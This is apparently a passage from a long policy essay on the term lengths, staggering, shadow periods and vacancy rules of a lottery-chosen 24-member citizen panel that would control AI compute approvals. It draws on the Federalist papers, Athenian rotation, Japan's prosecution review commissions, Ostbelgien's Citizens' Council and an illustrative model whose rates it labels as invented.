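The best-known case for experience comes from the *Federalist* papers, essays written in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist 53*, Madison defends two-year terms for the House of Representatives against a popular saying that tyranny begins where annual elections end. Connecticut and Rhode Island held elections every six months and South Carolina every two years, but Madison thought it would be hard to show that Connecticut or Rhode Island was better governed or freer than South Carolina. The comparison is crude, but it gives some reason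 to doubt that any one term length is clearly right.

Madison mainly argues that people can learn some of a legislator's work only by doing it, so terms should be proportional to the knowledge the work requires. National laws cover more than state laws, so national legislators need longer terms. The 18-month minimum for the panel of 24 rests on the same reasoning. Madison expected the job to become easier as records built up for new members to read. Keyholders could rely less on past records, because AI will keep changing what a normal request looks like.

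Madison also warned that the more new members an assembly has, the more easily they fall into "the snares that may be laid for them". He worried that the few members who were repeatedly re-elected and mastered the assembly's business might take advantage of the others. On a panel whose members can't return, only the staff could gain that kind of advantage. The theoric treasurer seems to have gained it over the Athenian boards.

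A short term can also end before anyone discovers cheating. Madison feared that someone who won a seat by fraud would serve most of a one-year term before the House could remove him. An investigation into a rigged panel lottery might take just as long. The Athenians partly avoided the problem by punishing officials after they left office.

Madison's argument for a Senate in *The Federalist 62* comes close to describing a citizen panel. He expected that people who left private occupations for a short time in office, and had no lasting motive to study public affairs, would make serious mistakes even if they were honest. As evidence he pointed to all the laws that American states had passed to repeal, explain or amend earlier ones. Each state election replaced about half the representatives, and new people brought new policies. This benefited the "moneyed few" who could afford to follow every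 change.

A panel with two-year terms would also replace half its members every year, although only three at a time. If its standards changed with each new group of members, a large AI company could pay people to study the members' questions and time its requests to suit them, while a university laboratory could not. Written standards and a file of past decisions would reduce the company's advantage. Madison, too, wanted to keep the short-serving House and put a smaller, longer-serving body beside it. In Athens, the public slaves were the long-serving body.

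Hamilton, in *Federalist, no. 72*, opposes any rule that would force a president out after a fixed time. He argues that such a rule would weaken the motive to work hard and tempt a greedy president to take what he could before leaving. It would also waste his experience, remove him even in an emergency, and make policy unstable. The point about experience applies well to a citizen panel, because a member who needs six months to learn the job and leaves after two years gives only 18 months of fully competent service.

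Hamilton's argument about motive applies less well to keyholders. He thought the most to expect from an official with no hope of staying was "the negative merit of not doing harm". That would be a poor record for a president, but it is a large part of what a panel wants from a keyholder. The evidence on temptation is also mixed, since the Italian mayors who could not run again attracted more bidders.

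### How much carries over

Athenian newcomers had far more general experience of government than keyholders would. Rhodes puts the number of adult male citizens at perhaps 60,000 before the Peloponnesian War of 431–404 BC and 30,000 after it. The Council took 500 of them every year, or about one in 60 after the war. The Assembly met about 40 times a year, and the courts needed hundreds of jurors at a time. A new councillor had probably watched the Council's proposals go through the Assembly for years and could ask a neighbour what the work was like.

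In a country of 50 million adults, a panel of 24 with two-year terms would need 12 new members a year, or about one in four million adults. Almost no new member would have met a keyholder before. The Athenians' one-year terms show that people can take up an unfamiliar post quickly when they already know the system around it, which is much easier than starting from nothing, as most new members would.

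A larger population does have advantages. Outsiders could not befriend likely members in advance, and the panel would never run short of people who had not served. The Athenians may have had more trouble finding enough new members. The limit of two years on the Council seems to have loosened by the middle of the third century BC, and Rhodes suggests that the change may date from 307/306, when the Council grew to 600 members.

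Rotation and public accounting were common in Greek cities with very different kinds of government, so they were clearly workable. We don't know whether those cities would have done better with longer terms, because nobody tested the two against each other. The officials' work was also mostly less technical than judging a compute request. They could see an unrepaired temple, weigh a trader's goods and cut open a coin to check whether it was false, but a misleading application may look no different from an honest one. Of the tasks the Council supervised, shipbuilding is perhaps the closest match to judging compute requests. The Athenians elected experts to do the technical work, and citizens chosen by lottery inspected the results.

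## Choosing the length of a term

The Athenians appointed the guardian of their keys for a single day and a councillor for a year. Modern writers who want to fill legislatures by lottery have suggested terms ranging from a day or two to five years. Five years is ordinary for an elected politician. Among the 70 democracies that Titiunik compared, the great majority of those with a single-chamber parliament elect it for four or five years. The advocates of lotteries disagree about capture and inexperience, two dangers that a panel with authority over AI compute also faces. Although they were not writing about compute, a panel can borrow their arguments where its work resembles a legislature's.

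### A new jury for every decision

The shortest term lasts for a single decision. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, came close to supporting this when they criticised a plan for a chamber of citizens who would serve for up to five years. They argue that long terms and a small membership expose members to lobbying and bribery. Outsiders have time to work out which members have the most influence, and this is easier if a few people keep the important committee seats. Elected politicians face the same pressure, but their parties limit how far they can act alone and have a reason to monitor them, whereas citizens chosen by lottery have no party. Owen and Smith could find no lottery-chosen body, ancient or modern, that held significant public power without regular rotation.

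Their alternative starts with a pool of 6,000 citizens, who would meet as a full group only for training. When a bill arrived, a lottery would send 150 to 300 of them to examine it, and those chosen would sit out the next session. New citizens would replace the pool every one to two years. An outsider would not know whom to approach until the draw, and would then have to win over dozens of people before they voted.

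Some newer proposals drop even the pool. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* would have juries of roughly 500 to 1,000 people choose between bills written by elected legislators. The worry is that people who sit for a long time acquire interests of their own and could raise their own pay, tamper with the lottery for their successors or take bribes. Tuttle, in *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?*, reached a similar design after about thirty years in the casino business, where clever people constantly look for rules to exploit. Each of Tuttle's juries would dissolve after one vote, and permanent bodies with no vote would handle drafting, administration and record-keeping. Shoemaker (2024), in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, adds that people who stop being legislators once they have legislated have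 no reason to favour legislators as a group.

A compute panel that rules on applications suits these designs well because it only responds to what others submit. Owen and Smith think small numbers, long service and specialisation may be unavoidable for a body that sets its own agenda, so they would have citizens only respond to proposals.

The drawbacks are much harder to accept. At four requests a month, juries of 150 would fill 7,200 places a year. If each of the 6,000 people in the pool needed the 90 hours or so that British Columbia's citizens spent learning, training would take 540,000 hours every two years, or 270,000 a year. The 24 keyholders, at 30 hours a month each, would give 8,640 hours a year. Training the pool alone would therefore take about thirty times as much of citizens' time. Applicants would also have to show commercial secrets to 150 new people every week or so, and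 would reasonably expect leaks.

Jurors would need less teaching if they only had to hear two sides argue. newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* outlines a system in which juries meet for a day or two, listen to the arguments for and against a bill, and vote in secret without discussing it. This works only if somebody can argue the other side well. For a compute request that is partly secret, the opponent would have to be someone who had seen many applications and could tell what was missing. Even with such short juries, the system apparently needs some citizens to serve longer. Separate review panels examine bills before the juries see them, and their members serve for a year or more so that they can develop expertise.

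Frequent teaching also gives teachers power. Bagg (2022) argues that any proper education for lay legislators would give facilitators and other well-placed people many opportunities to manipulate them, and would instead use lotteries to obtain independent judgements. A permanent teaching staff with a new class every week would have an advantage, perhaps a greater one than the theoric treasurer had in Athens.

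The best reply to Owen and Smith is that a panel has duties that continue after a vote. Suppose it approves a training run on condition that the developer reports the results of a safety test after 30 days. A jury that has dissolved can't read the report or notice that it never came. A new jury also couldn't stop a dangerous job overnight. The jury-based proposal would leave most emergency powers with the elected legislature, because selecting, convening and informing a jury may take too long in an emergency. A compute panel that must act within hours needs members who are already serving.

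### One year

A one-year term keeps some of the protection of a jury and allows a little continuity. *Lottery and Legislative Powers* (2010) defends a chamber of citizens chosen by lot for a year, but opposes giving them full powers to set their own agenda and draft laws. It replies to Yoram Gat, who thinks that vetoing laws responsibly takes exactly the same skills as drafting them, so citizens fit to do one are fit to do both.

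Gat is probably partly right. A keyholder who can't tell how much compute a project should need will judge it poorly, even if they never have to design one. But vetoing an application takes less knowledge than designing a project, because a member who notices that the application doesn't add up can refuse it or demand an explanation without knowing how to fix it. A one-year term is therefore less unreasonable for keyholders than for people who write laws, though it would still leave the problem that half the panel would always be beginners.

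### Guerrero's three years

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher, calls government by lottery "lottocracy". *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes his original version, in which each legislature would cover one area, such as agriculture or tax. It would have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 leaving each year. Guerrero's later book proposes 20 legislatures of 450 members, each with 150 newcomers a year. According to a review in Boston Review, only the 300 members in their second or third year would choose which proposals the legislature takes up. This is a sensible precaution, and a compute panel could adopt it by letting only members who have served at least six months decide which requests need a full hearing.

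Three years is meant to be long enough for members to study one subject in detail, but short enough that companies have little reason to win them over. A company that wins over a rising politician may benefit for decades, while a member of one of Guerrero's legislatures has a small say over one policy area and soon leaves. Slater also reports a reply by Lachlan Umbers, who points out that the experts advising the members would still be worth winning over, and that inexperienced members may be easier to influence.

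Guerrero's argument about investment is weaker for a panel of 24. Defeating a bill in a legislature of 450 takes at least 225 votes, while nine keyholders can block a computing job worth billions. Influence over a keyholder with a three-year term would be a far better investment than influence over a member of Guerrero's agriculture legislature with the same term, so the panel can't simply adopt three years.

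One objection to the three-year term, raised in the discussion around *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024), is that members would be thinking about what they might be offered when it ends, and so would no longer resemble the public. Boston Review's reviewer asks why the term should be so short. If Guerrero's safeguards against capture work, a lottery could pick people at 18 to serve for life, which would give them far more time to become experts. The reviewer does not want life terms, but uses the example to argue that the limit lacks a justification. A fairly obvious justification is that safeguards sometimes fail without anyone noticing, and a fixed term removes the captured member anyway.

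The same reviewer doubts that three years is enough to teach people to evaluate expert testimony, since 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level. This worry is serious for a body that has to understand all of water policy, but less so for a panel that repeatedly answers one narrow question.

### Gastil and Wright's two or five years

Gastil and Wright, whose plan Owen and Smith were criticising, want a single chamber of citizens that deals with every subject and sits alongside an elected chamber. In one of their two designs, citizens serve for two years and may choose to stay for two more. This lets people return quickly to their work and families, while those who want to achieve more can continue. In the other, citizens serve for five years, and about a fifth of the chamber leaves each year. Members could resign early but would be expected to serve at least two years.

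Gastil and Wright reject short-lived bodies because they think only a continuing assembly has time to weigh one policy against another and work out large reforms. Shoemaker lists related objections to fast rotation, including the loss of institutional memory and the danger that each new group will undo the last one's work. A compute panel might, for example, approve a project in March and refuse an almost identical one in September because different people were voting, which would understandably infuriate developers.

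The panel needs to remember its own decisions and apply them consistently. That takes much less than five years in office, and good records can meet part of the need. The case for five years depends on broader work, such as weighing a hospital budget against a defence budget, which the panel doesn't do.

Longer terms also make an unwilling member a bigger problem. Gastil and Wright suggest borrowing an idea from the online retailer Zappos, which offers its trainees about three months' pay to leave. Roughly one in seven accepts. A panel could make the same offer after the introductory course, before an uninterested member has done any harm and while a replacement still has time to catch up.

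*The Optimal Length of Political Terms*, by Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada, presents a formal model for elected politicians. It balances the losses from changing policy whenever another party wins against the average quality of office-holders. The best term is longer when voters care more about that quality and shorter when candidates undergo less scrutiny. Members picked by lottery undergo hardly any scrutiny beyond a background check, which is a reason for shorter terms. The rest of the model applies poorly to them because it depends on parties and elections.

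### What existing oversight bodies do

Two bodies that oversee technology companies have published their terms of office. Both appoint experts rather than selecting members by lottery, so they are evidence of what designers have chosen and how terms work in practice, but not of how ordinary citizens behave.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the shorter term. Its trustees serve for one year and elect future trustees, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The full trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, and it may contain further rules about who can serve and for how long.

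Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms, but some have served longer and one left sooner. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that two trustees who had served since the trust's founding in 2023 had concluded their terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee that same month and left in August to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of the job affected any decision, but his move shows that a one-year term by itself leaves an overseer free to join the company within months.

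Cuéllar's departure also left two of the trust's five seats empty until Stubbs arrived in October. Two vacancies would matter much less on a panel of 24. Very short terms are risky for a small body if the people who choose its members are slow.

Meta's Oversight Board rules on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is one of the few outside panels whose decisions bind a large technology company, though it is not strictly an AI body. Under the bylaws it adopted in June 2025, members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years (Oversight Board, 2025). Renewal is close to automatic because the managers approve anyone who wants to stay and has fulfilled the contract. When the first terms ended, the board renewed 17 members at once.

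For judging independence, the board's term is therefore closer to nine years than to three. Schemes are best compared by the longest total service their rules allow, because the length of one term means little if members can usually serve another.

The Oversight Board also sets different terms for different jobs, which is perhaps its most useful practice to copy. Members normally serve on the case selection committee for a year, in rotation. Co-chairs serve three-year terms, for at most six years, and people who have already spent a year on the board get preference. A member can therefore gain experience over a long term but control which cases the board hears for only part of it.

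### A model of the 24 seats

The arguments so far favour a term longer than a jury's service and shorter than five years. A simple model can show how the danger of capture trades off against the danger of deception within that range. The earlier evidence suggests that capture grows with time in office and that newcomers are easier to deceive, but it doesn't show how fast or by how much, so **all the rates in the model are invented**.

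This example assumes that each honest member has a 1% chance of capture every month, and that a particular deception works on 40% of members with less than six months' service and on 20% of the others. The deception is easier to spot than the hidden flaw in the earlier voting example. New members still join every three months.

The number of captured members peaks just before an intake, when everyone has served longest. With one-year terms, six members have served for three months, six for six months, six for nine and six for twelve. Their chances of having been captured are 3.0%, 5.9%, 8.6% and 11.4%. Adding these up and multiplying by six gives an average of 1.7 captured members. The number of deceived members peaks just after an intake, when 12 of the 24 are still in their first six months. On average, the deception works on 4.8 of those 12 and 2.4 of the other 12, or 7.2 in all.

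| Term | New members each quarter | Captured seats just before an intake | Chance of nine or more captured | Deceived seats just after an intake | Chance of nine or more deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 1.1 | 1 in 2 million | 9.6 | 67% |
| 12 months | 6 | 1.7 | 1 in 40,000 | 7.2 | 27% |
| 24 months | 3 | 3.0 | 1 in 600 | 6.0 | 12% |
| 36 months | 2 | 4.2 | 1 in 70 | 5.6 | 8% |

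The capture figures are higher than those for a 10% yearly rate in the earlier table, partly because 1% a month comes to 11.4% a year and partly because these figures are for the worst day of the quarter. The chances of nine captured seats assume that every seat has the average risk of capture, independent of the others. The deception figures assume that members decide independently.

Lengthening the term from six months to twelve is well worthwhile, since it reduces the number of deceived seats by 2.4 and adds only 0.7 captured ones. Going from one year to two results in 1.2 fewer deceived seats but 1.3 more captured ones. A third year reduces deceived seats by only 0.4 and adds another 1.2 captured ones. Each extension prevents less deception because the panel soon has few beginners left to replace with veterans, while outsiders keep capturing members every month.

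An outsider who wants a harmless job refused could use both methods, capturing some members in advance and then using a false alarm to frighten the others. Just after an intake, the average number of seats compromised by either method is 9.8 with six-month terms, 8.0 with one-year terms, 7.7 with 18-month terms, 7.9 with two-year terms and 8.4 with three-year terms. The differences between 12, 18 and 24 months are too small to show which is best, because a slight change to the invented rates would reorder them. It is more worrying that, whatever the term, the outsider gets within about one seat of the nine needed to block.

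Adding the two kinds of seat together also ignores that a captured seat is worse than a deceived one. A deceived member is wrong about one request and may be right about the next, but a captured member votes for the outsider on every request until the term ends. Giving more weight to captured seats would favour the shorter terms.

### When the assumptions change

If new members are no easier to deceive than experienced ones, and the deception works on 20% of each group, it fools 4.8 members at every term length. Only capture then varies with term length, and six months looks best, although members would still need time to learn the work. The case for terms longer than a year therefore depends heavily on new members being easier to deceive, and nobody has measured that difference on a panel like this.

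Members could also be captured mainly at the start of their terms. Some will arrive with serious debts or a relative at an AI company, and an outsider who finds them early doesn't need a long friendship to capture them. Suppose each member has a 9% chance of capture in the first three months and none afterwards. Just before an intake, outsiders then hold an average of 2.2 seats whether the term is six months or three years. Shorter terms don't help because each departing member is replaced by someone about to enter the risky period. In that case the panel should choose a long term and focus on checking new members.

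Moderate terms do much better under the one-year delay considered earlier, which is more plausible for most citizens. If each citizen has a 1% monthly chance of being captured after the first year, the average number of captured seats is zero with one-year terms, 0.9 with two-year terms and 2.0 with three-year terms.

The model is least reliable when members are deceived together. With two-year terms, six members are deceived on average, and if each is deceived independently, the chance that at least 16 are deceived is less than 1 in 50,000. Suppose instead that everyone relies on the same briefing, and a false one has a 25% chance of fooling all 24 members and otherwise fools nobody. The average is still six, but a quarter of false briefings get a dangerous job approved, whatever the length of the term.

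A panel that worries about this should divide its sources of information before it changes its term length. Tuttle suggests having several independent juries examine the same proposal and treating disagreement between them as a sign that something went wrong earlier. Splitting the panel between two technical advisers, as in the earlier test for dependence on an adviser, would work similarly. But if both advisers relied on the same false document from the applicant, both halves would probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

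### Choosing by task

The panel should choose a term for each task, starting with how long the task takes to learn. Where approval needs two thirds of the votes, the minimum term is still three times the learning period. The panel should then lengthen the term only while the extra months reduce the number of deceived members by more than they increase the number of captured ones. It should also consider how much harm one captured member could do and whether the task continues after a vote.

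For **routine approval**, that minimum is 18 months. In the model, lengthening the term from 12 months to 18 reduces the number of deceived seats by 0.8 and adds 0.6 captured ones. Going on to 24 months reduces deceived seats by only another 0.4 and adds another 0.6 captured ones. If outsiders need a year before they can capture anyone, those last six months prevent about as many deceived seats as they add captured ones, and a panel could reasonably choose two years to get more use from the members it has trained. To justify three years, it would need evidence that capture is slower than the model assumes or that learning takes most of a year.

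**Emergency refusal** should have a separate, much shorter term. Members need to be reachable at any hour, and few people with jobs and children could do that for two years. They also don't need long experience if they have clear rules and have done two quarterly drills. A lottery could pick six members each quarter from those who have served for at least six months. With two-year terms, 18 members would be eligible just after each intake, so a typical member would be on call for two quarters out of eight.

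Any three of the six could stop a running job for 72 hours. After that, it would stay stopped only if nine members of the full panel refused to let it resume. The threshold of three is low because a needless pause delays the job by three days, while missing a real emergency could do much more harm. At the model's rates, outsiders would have captured about 15% of eligible members just before an intake. They would then control at least three of the six places about 5% of the time, enough to force a needless pause, and at least four about 0.6% of the time, enough to prevent a justified one.

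The six should have no power to approve anything. Otherwise an outsider could invent an emergency to get a job past six people instead of 24. Releasing extra compute to people dealing with a crisis should still need 16 signatures, unless the law lets an official act first and the panel review it afterwards.

**Setting general rules**, such as how large a job must be before it needs approval, suits a fresh jury of a few hundred people. The question comes up perhaps once a year and can wait while the jurors spend several weekends learning about it. The facts are mostly public, so opposing sides can debate them openly, and companies have very little time to befriend jurors who go home afterwards. The keyholders could explain how the existing rules have worked, but they should not vote on how much power their own panel holds.

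## Replacing members in stages

A 24-member panel with two-year terms could replace all its members at once every two years, or replace a few at a time so that their terms overlap. The second method is called staggering, and the examples so far have assumed it. With quarterly intakes, three members leave and three join every quarter, so at any moment six of the 24 have served less than six months.

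Staggering keeps the beginners from all serving at the same time, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of inexperience, because each member still spends six months out of 24 as a beginner. In the earlier example of an application with a hidden flaw, 24 members who all started on the same day would stop the application 12% of the time during their first six months and 92% of the time after that, or about 72% on average. A staggered panel would stop it 80% of the time throughout. That is only slightly better on average, but it is much better during the first six months, which is when a dishonest applicant would apply.

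Staggering also lowers the peak in captured seats, which comes at the end of the term rather than the start. If outsiders win over 1% of honest members each month, a panel whose members all started together would average 5.1 captured seats on its last day, with about a 5% chance of nine or more. The staggered panel never averages more than 3.0, and its chance of nine or more stays below 0.2%.

### Slowing down a rigged lottery

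Staggering also protects against someone who controls the lottery. An outsider could bribe the official who runs the draw and fill every new seat with people who will vote as instructed. These members would be loyal to the outsider from their first day, so a ban on private contact with applicants would not stop them. If the whole panel changed at once, one rigged draw would give the outsider all 24 seats. With quarterly intakes, the outsider has to keep rigging draws without being caught.

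| Term | New members per intake | Rigged intakes needed for 9 seats | Rigged intakes needed for 16 seats | Time from first rigged intake to 16 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 months |
| 18 months | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 months |
| 2 years | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 months |
| 3 years | 2 | 5 | 8 | 21 months |

This argument for longer terms would hold even if members knew the whole job on their first day. How often the panel holds intakes has little effect on how quickly an outsider gains seats. With two-year terms, an outsider gets the ninth seat six months after the first rigged intake if the panel replaces three members a quarter, and eight months after if it replaces one a month.

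The extra time helps only if somebody checks the lottery. Suppose an auditor examines the draws once a year and the rigging starts just after an audit. With one-year or 18-month terms, the outsider could approve a dangerous job before the next audit. With two-year terms, the auditor would find the outsider holding at most 15 seats, one short of the number needed to approve a job but more than the nine needed to block one. To catch a blockade in time, someone would have to check every draw.

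This argument is stronger the easier the lottery is to rig. If the draw depends on software that one office controls, it is a fairly good reason to prefer two years to one. If witnesses can verify each draw on the spot, little of the argument remains, and it would be odd to accept a greater risk of ordinary capture to guard against rigging.

### Starting with unequal terms

The first members of a new panel all start together, so they need terms of different lengths to avoid all leaving together. The panel can assign these terms by lot, as Argentina did for the deputies elected in 1983. Dal Bó and Rossi explain that each party's and province's deputies were split roughly equally between the two groups in that draw, so the draw could not make any large party lose most of its seats two years later. A compute panel could balance its groups by age, sex and region for the same reason.

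The other way is to give some of the first members longer terms. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, did this with its Customer Standing Committee. Appointments normally last two years, but at least half of the first appointees were to serve three. The stated purpose was "continuity and knowledge retention".

For a panel with two-year terms, a plain lottery would give three founders a term of three months, three a term of six months, and so on up to 24 months. The first six founders would leave before they had been of much use. Knowing this from the start, they might also work less hard than their colleagues, as Argentina's short-term legislators did. Adding nine months to every founder's term would be better, since the first three would then leave after a year and the last three after 33 months. At a capture rate of 1% a month, the average number of captured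 seats would peak at about 3.4 rather than 3.0, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for giving those six founders time to be useful.

Neither method helps with the first six months, when every member is a beginner. They could spend that time practising on old or invented requests while a regulator makes the real decisions.

The founding lottery is also the only time a rigged draw could fill the whole panel. Four separate offices could each draw six founders. An outsider who corrupted one office would then control six seats, too few to block anything, and would need to corrupt three offices to get 16.

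### Japan's review commissions

Since 1949, Japan has staggered the terms of citizens chosen by lot for its Prosecution Review Commissions. Each commission consists of 11 voters who examine prosecutors' decisions not to charge a suspect. The *Law for the Inquest of Prosecution* (1948) set six-month terms and replaced members every three months, alternating between five and six. Each commission drew its first 11 members on 31 January 1949. To start the rotation, a lottery gave three-month terms to six of them and six-month terms to the other five.

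Members still serve six-month terms, and half are replaced every quarter. The city of Kariya's *検察審査会制度について*, a guide to the system for residents, explains that this design helps the work run smoothly because about half the members always have some experience of reviewing cases. The guide does not measure whether the design works.

Japan's Ministry of Justice counted 165 prosecution review commissions in its *White paper on crime 2012*. *検察審査会制度を問い直す* (Oda, 2014) reports that more than 500,000 people had served as members or reserves over 65 years. A country can clearly rotate members very quickly for decades without running out of citizens.

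These members need much less specialised knowledge than keyholders would. They ask whether a prosecutor's decision fits ordinary people's sense of what is right, and they can call on a lawyer for advice. They also see few cases. The commissions received 2,196 in 2025, according to the Courts of Japan, or about 13 each if the number of commissions hasn't changed. A member would see six or seven in a six-month term, compared with 24 requests on the compute panel in the same period.

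The voting rule gives newcomers a lot of power. The 1948 law required eight of the 11 votes to recommend a prosecution, so four members could block a recommendation. The latest intake always holds five or six seats, enough to block one by itself, and the longer-serving members needed at least two newcomers' votes to pass one.

Nobody seems to have measured how the newest members perform. *Japan's Reformed Prosecution Review Commission*, a 2019 article, reports a conviction rate of 20% in the first eight cases of mandatory prosecution after the commissions gained the power to override prosecutors in 2009. Japan's usual rate is above 99%, but prosecutors had already declined these eight cases, presumably because many were weak. The 20% figure also combines the votes of new and older members, so it can't show whether either group judged badly.

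There is one hint that members lean on professionals. In 2013, the lawyers Kawai, Yasuda and Kaido sent a petition to a Tokyo commission considering their case. It quotes a newspaper interview in which a former member wondered whether professionals had steered the discussion. This is one man's impression, and the lawyers had an interest in the outcome, but one would expect members to rely on professionals when nobody on a commission has served for more than six months.

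### The Citizens' Council in German-speaking Belgium

In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community (Ostbelgien), a region of about 77,000 people, created a permanent Citizens' Council. The Council chooses topics for temporary citizens' assemblies and follows up their recommendations. *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019) describes the original rules. A lottery picks 24 members, the same number as the panel of 24, for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. If the members can't reach a consensus, a decision needs two thirds of those present.

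When all 24 members are present, a decision needs 16 votes. Eight newcomers join at each rotation, so the other 16 members can pass a decision without them if they all agree, and the newcomers would need one more vote to block it. OIDP, an international network for participatory democracy, says the 18-month term is meant to avoid terms as long as a parliament's and to give every resident a chance to take part, two reasons unrelated to how long the work takes to learn.

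The six political groups in parliament each named one member of the first Council, a lottery picked six from an earlier citizens' panel on childcare, and another lottery picked twelve from the general population. The party nominees had to leave in the first rotation, which staggered the terms. A compute panel that needed a few appointed experts at the beginning could likewise replace them first.

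In practice the rotation slowed down. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Council replaced a third of its members after each assembly and that healthy turnover took some time to achieve, partly because of the pandemic. The first five years had six assemblies, or one every ten months, so a member who stayed for three would have served about two and a half years instead of 18 months. Parliament has since changed the rules, and Pesch, reporting for the Belgian broadcaster BRF, says it has aligned the length of Council members' terms with the assemblies. Assemblies now take place about once a year.

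A compute panel should schedule its intakes by date rather than by workload. Otherwise a quiet year, or a company that delays its applications, would extend every member's term, including that of any member the company had already won over.

Velghe and colleagues find that the Council is slowly developing good habits of discussion, and that its members now press ministers more actively to act on recommendations. The work also seems to have continued through changes of membership. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025. But none of this evidence compares new Council members with longer-serving ones. Niessen and Reuchamps also helped to design the system and belong to the team that observes it, so they are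 well informed but not entirely detached.

### How many to replace, and how often

A panel of 24 with two-year terms could replace one member a month, three a quarter, six every half year or twelve a year. Under the first three schedules, about six members are in their first six months at any time. Yearly intakes are worse because half the panel is new for six months and nobody is new for the next six. This pattern gives a dishonest applicant an obvious time to apply.

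Monthly intakes would require twelve introductory courses a year, each for one person, and the panel would have to renew its key shares every month. Somebody who joins alone may also find it harder to speak up than somebody who joins with two others. Half-yearly intakes would require only two courses, but six beginners would start on the same day. Quarterly intakes of three people are a sensible compromise, though half-yearly ones would not be much worse.

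If the panel draws a sub-panel of 12 for each request, it also has to decide how many newcomers may sit on one. An ordinary lottery would pick three of the six newcomers on average, but about 8% of the time it would pick five or all six. The panel can avoid this by drawing three names from the newcomers and nine from everyone else. This has almost no downside, because each member still has an even chance of being picked.

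On the full panel, where everyone votes, the only way to limit newcomers is to count their votes differently. For example, approval might require 16 votes, including at least 12 from the 18 experienced members. This would stop six deceived newcomers from supplying the last six votes for a dangerous request. But it would also let seven experienced members block any request, when blocking would otherwise take nine members. Since the panel is already easier to block than to take over, the rule probably does more harm than good.

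### Learning before voting

A better way to protect newcomers is a shadow period, in which a new member attends meetings and reads the papers but doesn't yet hold a key share. With a six-month shadow period, every voting member would have finished learning, and the panel would stop the flawed application 92% of the time. Lengthening the term from two years to three would raise the rate from 80% to only 85%.

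The shadow period requires extra people. The number of shadow members is 24 times the length of the shadow period, divided by the time each member then spends voting.

| Shadow period | Time spent voting | Extra members at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 years | 3 |
| 6 months | 2 years | 6 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 8 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 12 |

Eight extra members, each giving 30 hours a month, would add 2,880 hours a year to the keyholders' current 8,640. Applicants would also have to show their secrets to 32 people instead of 24.

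Outsiders can also capture shadow members before they have a vote. Suppose a panel keeps total service at two years, with six months of shadowing and 18 months of voting. In the model from the previous section, this reduces deceived seats from 6.0 to 4.8 but raises captured seats from 3.0 to 3.6, because every voting member has already served at least six months. The change is worthwhile if outsiders need a year to win anybody over, but more doubtful if they can start winning members over at once. Keeping shadow members' names confidential and keeping the members away from applicants would both help.

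People also may not learn as much by watching as by deciding. If six months of watching closes only half the gap between a newcomer and a veteran, the panel with 18 months of voting would stop the flawed application about 85% of the time instead of 92%. A shadow member should therefore write down a verdict on every request before the real vote and compare it with the result afterwards.

The nearest working example is the Belgian rule that Council members must already have sat in a citizens' assembly, so every new member has some experience of deliberation. But Velghe and colleagues observe that for most people who aren't used to politics or public speaking, taking part once is not always enough to make them confident enough to shape the process. Some new Council members may therefore still be reluctant to speak.

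The Belgian rule also makes future members easier to predict. Each assembly has 25 to 50 people, and eight Council seats become free each time, so roughly one in six to one in three of those who attend will eventually join the Council. If a compute panel recruited this way, a company could befriend everyone in the pool before the draw, so shadowing after the draw is safer.

### Filling empty seats

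Some members will leave early. Of the 254 Argentine deputies elected in 1983, three resigned and five died within two years, or about 3% in total. Citizens who never sought the job will probably leave more often, because of illness, a move or a new baby. If 10% left each year, the panel would lose two or three members a year. With quarterly intakes, a vacated seat would stay empty for about six weeks on average, so an average of only 0.3 seats would be empty at any time.

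Ordinary departures are therefore not a serious problem, but losing several members at once would be. An epidemic could keep five members at home, or a campaign of threats could make five resign. Either would leave only 19 members, and four refusals would then block a request.

A Japanese prosecution review commission can't meet unless all 11 seats are filled. Courts of Japan's *55周年を迎えた検察審査会* (2003) explains that a lottery picks 11 reserves in advance, in the same way as the members. Under the 1948 law, the commission invited reserves to its meetings along with the members, so a reserve who stepped in may already have been familiar with the work. The Belgian decree also allows the Council to draw replacements ahead of time.

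A compute panel with shadow members would already have reserves. The member closest to finishing the shadow period could fill an empty seat, which would recover some of the cost of having extra people. A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing member's term. If every replacement started a full term, the exit dates would gradually bunch together and the panel would lose the benefit of staggering.

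The panel should guard the reserve lottery as carefully as the main one. Japan's 1948 law made the main draw hard to rig. Local election committees drew 100 candidates for each intake, and the commission's secretariat then drew the members from that list in front of a judge, a prosecutor and a municipal official. But when a seat fell vacant, the commission's chair drew the replacement with only one of its secretaries as a witness. On a compute panel, an outsider who controlled a draw like that could frighten members into resigning and choose their successors without waiting for the next intake.

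### Problems that come with overlapping terms

Longer-serving members know the procedure, the staff and each other, so newcomers may simply follow them. The Japanese and Belgian bodies limit this by changing their leaders often. A Japanese commission elects a new chair after every intake, and the Belgian Council's presidency alternates between a man and a woman every six months. A compute panel could go further and pick its chair by lot each quarter from the members who have finished learning. The lot would sometimes pick a poor chair, but that person would serve for only three months.

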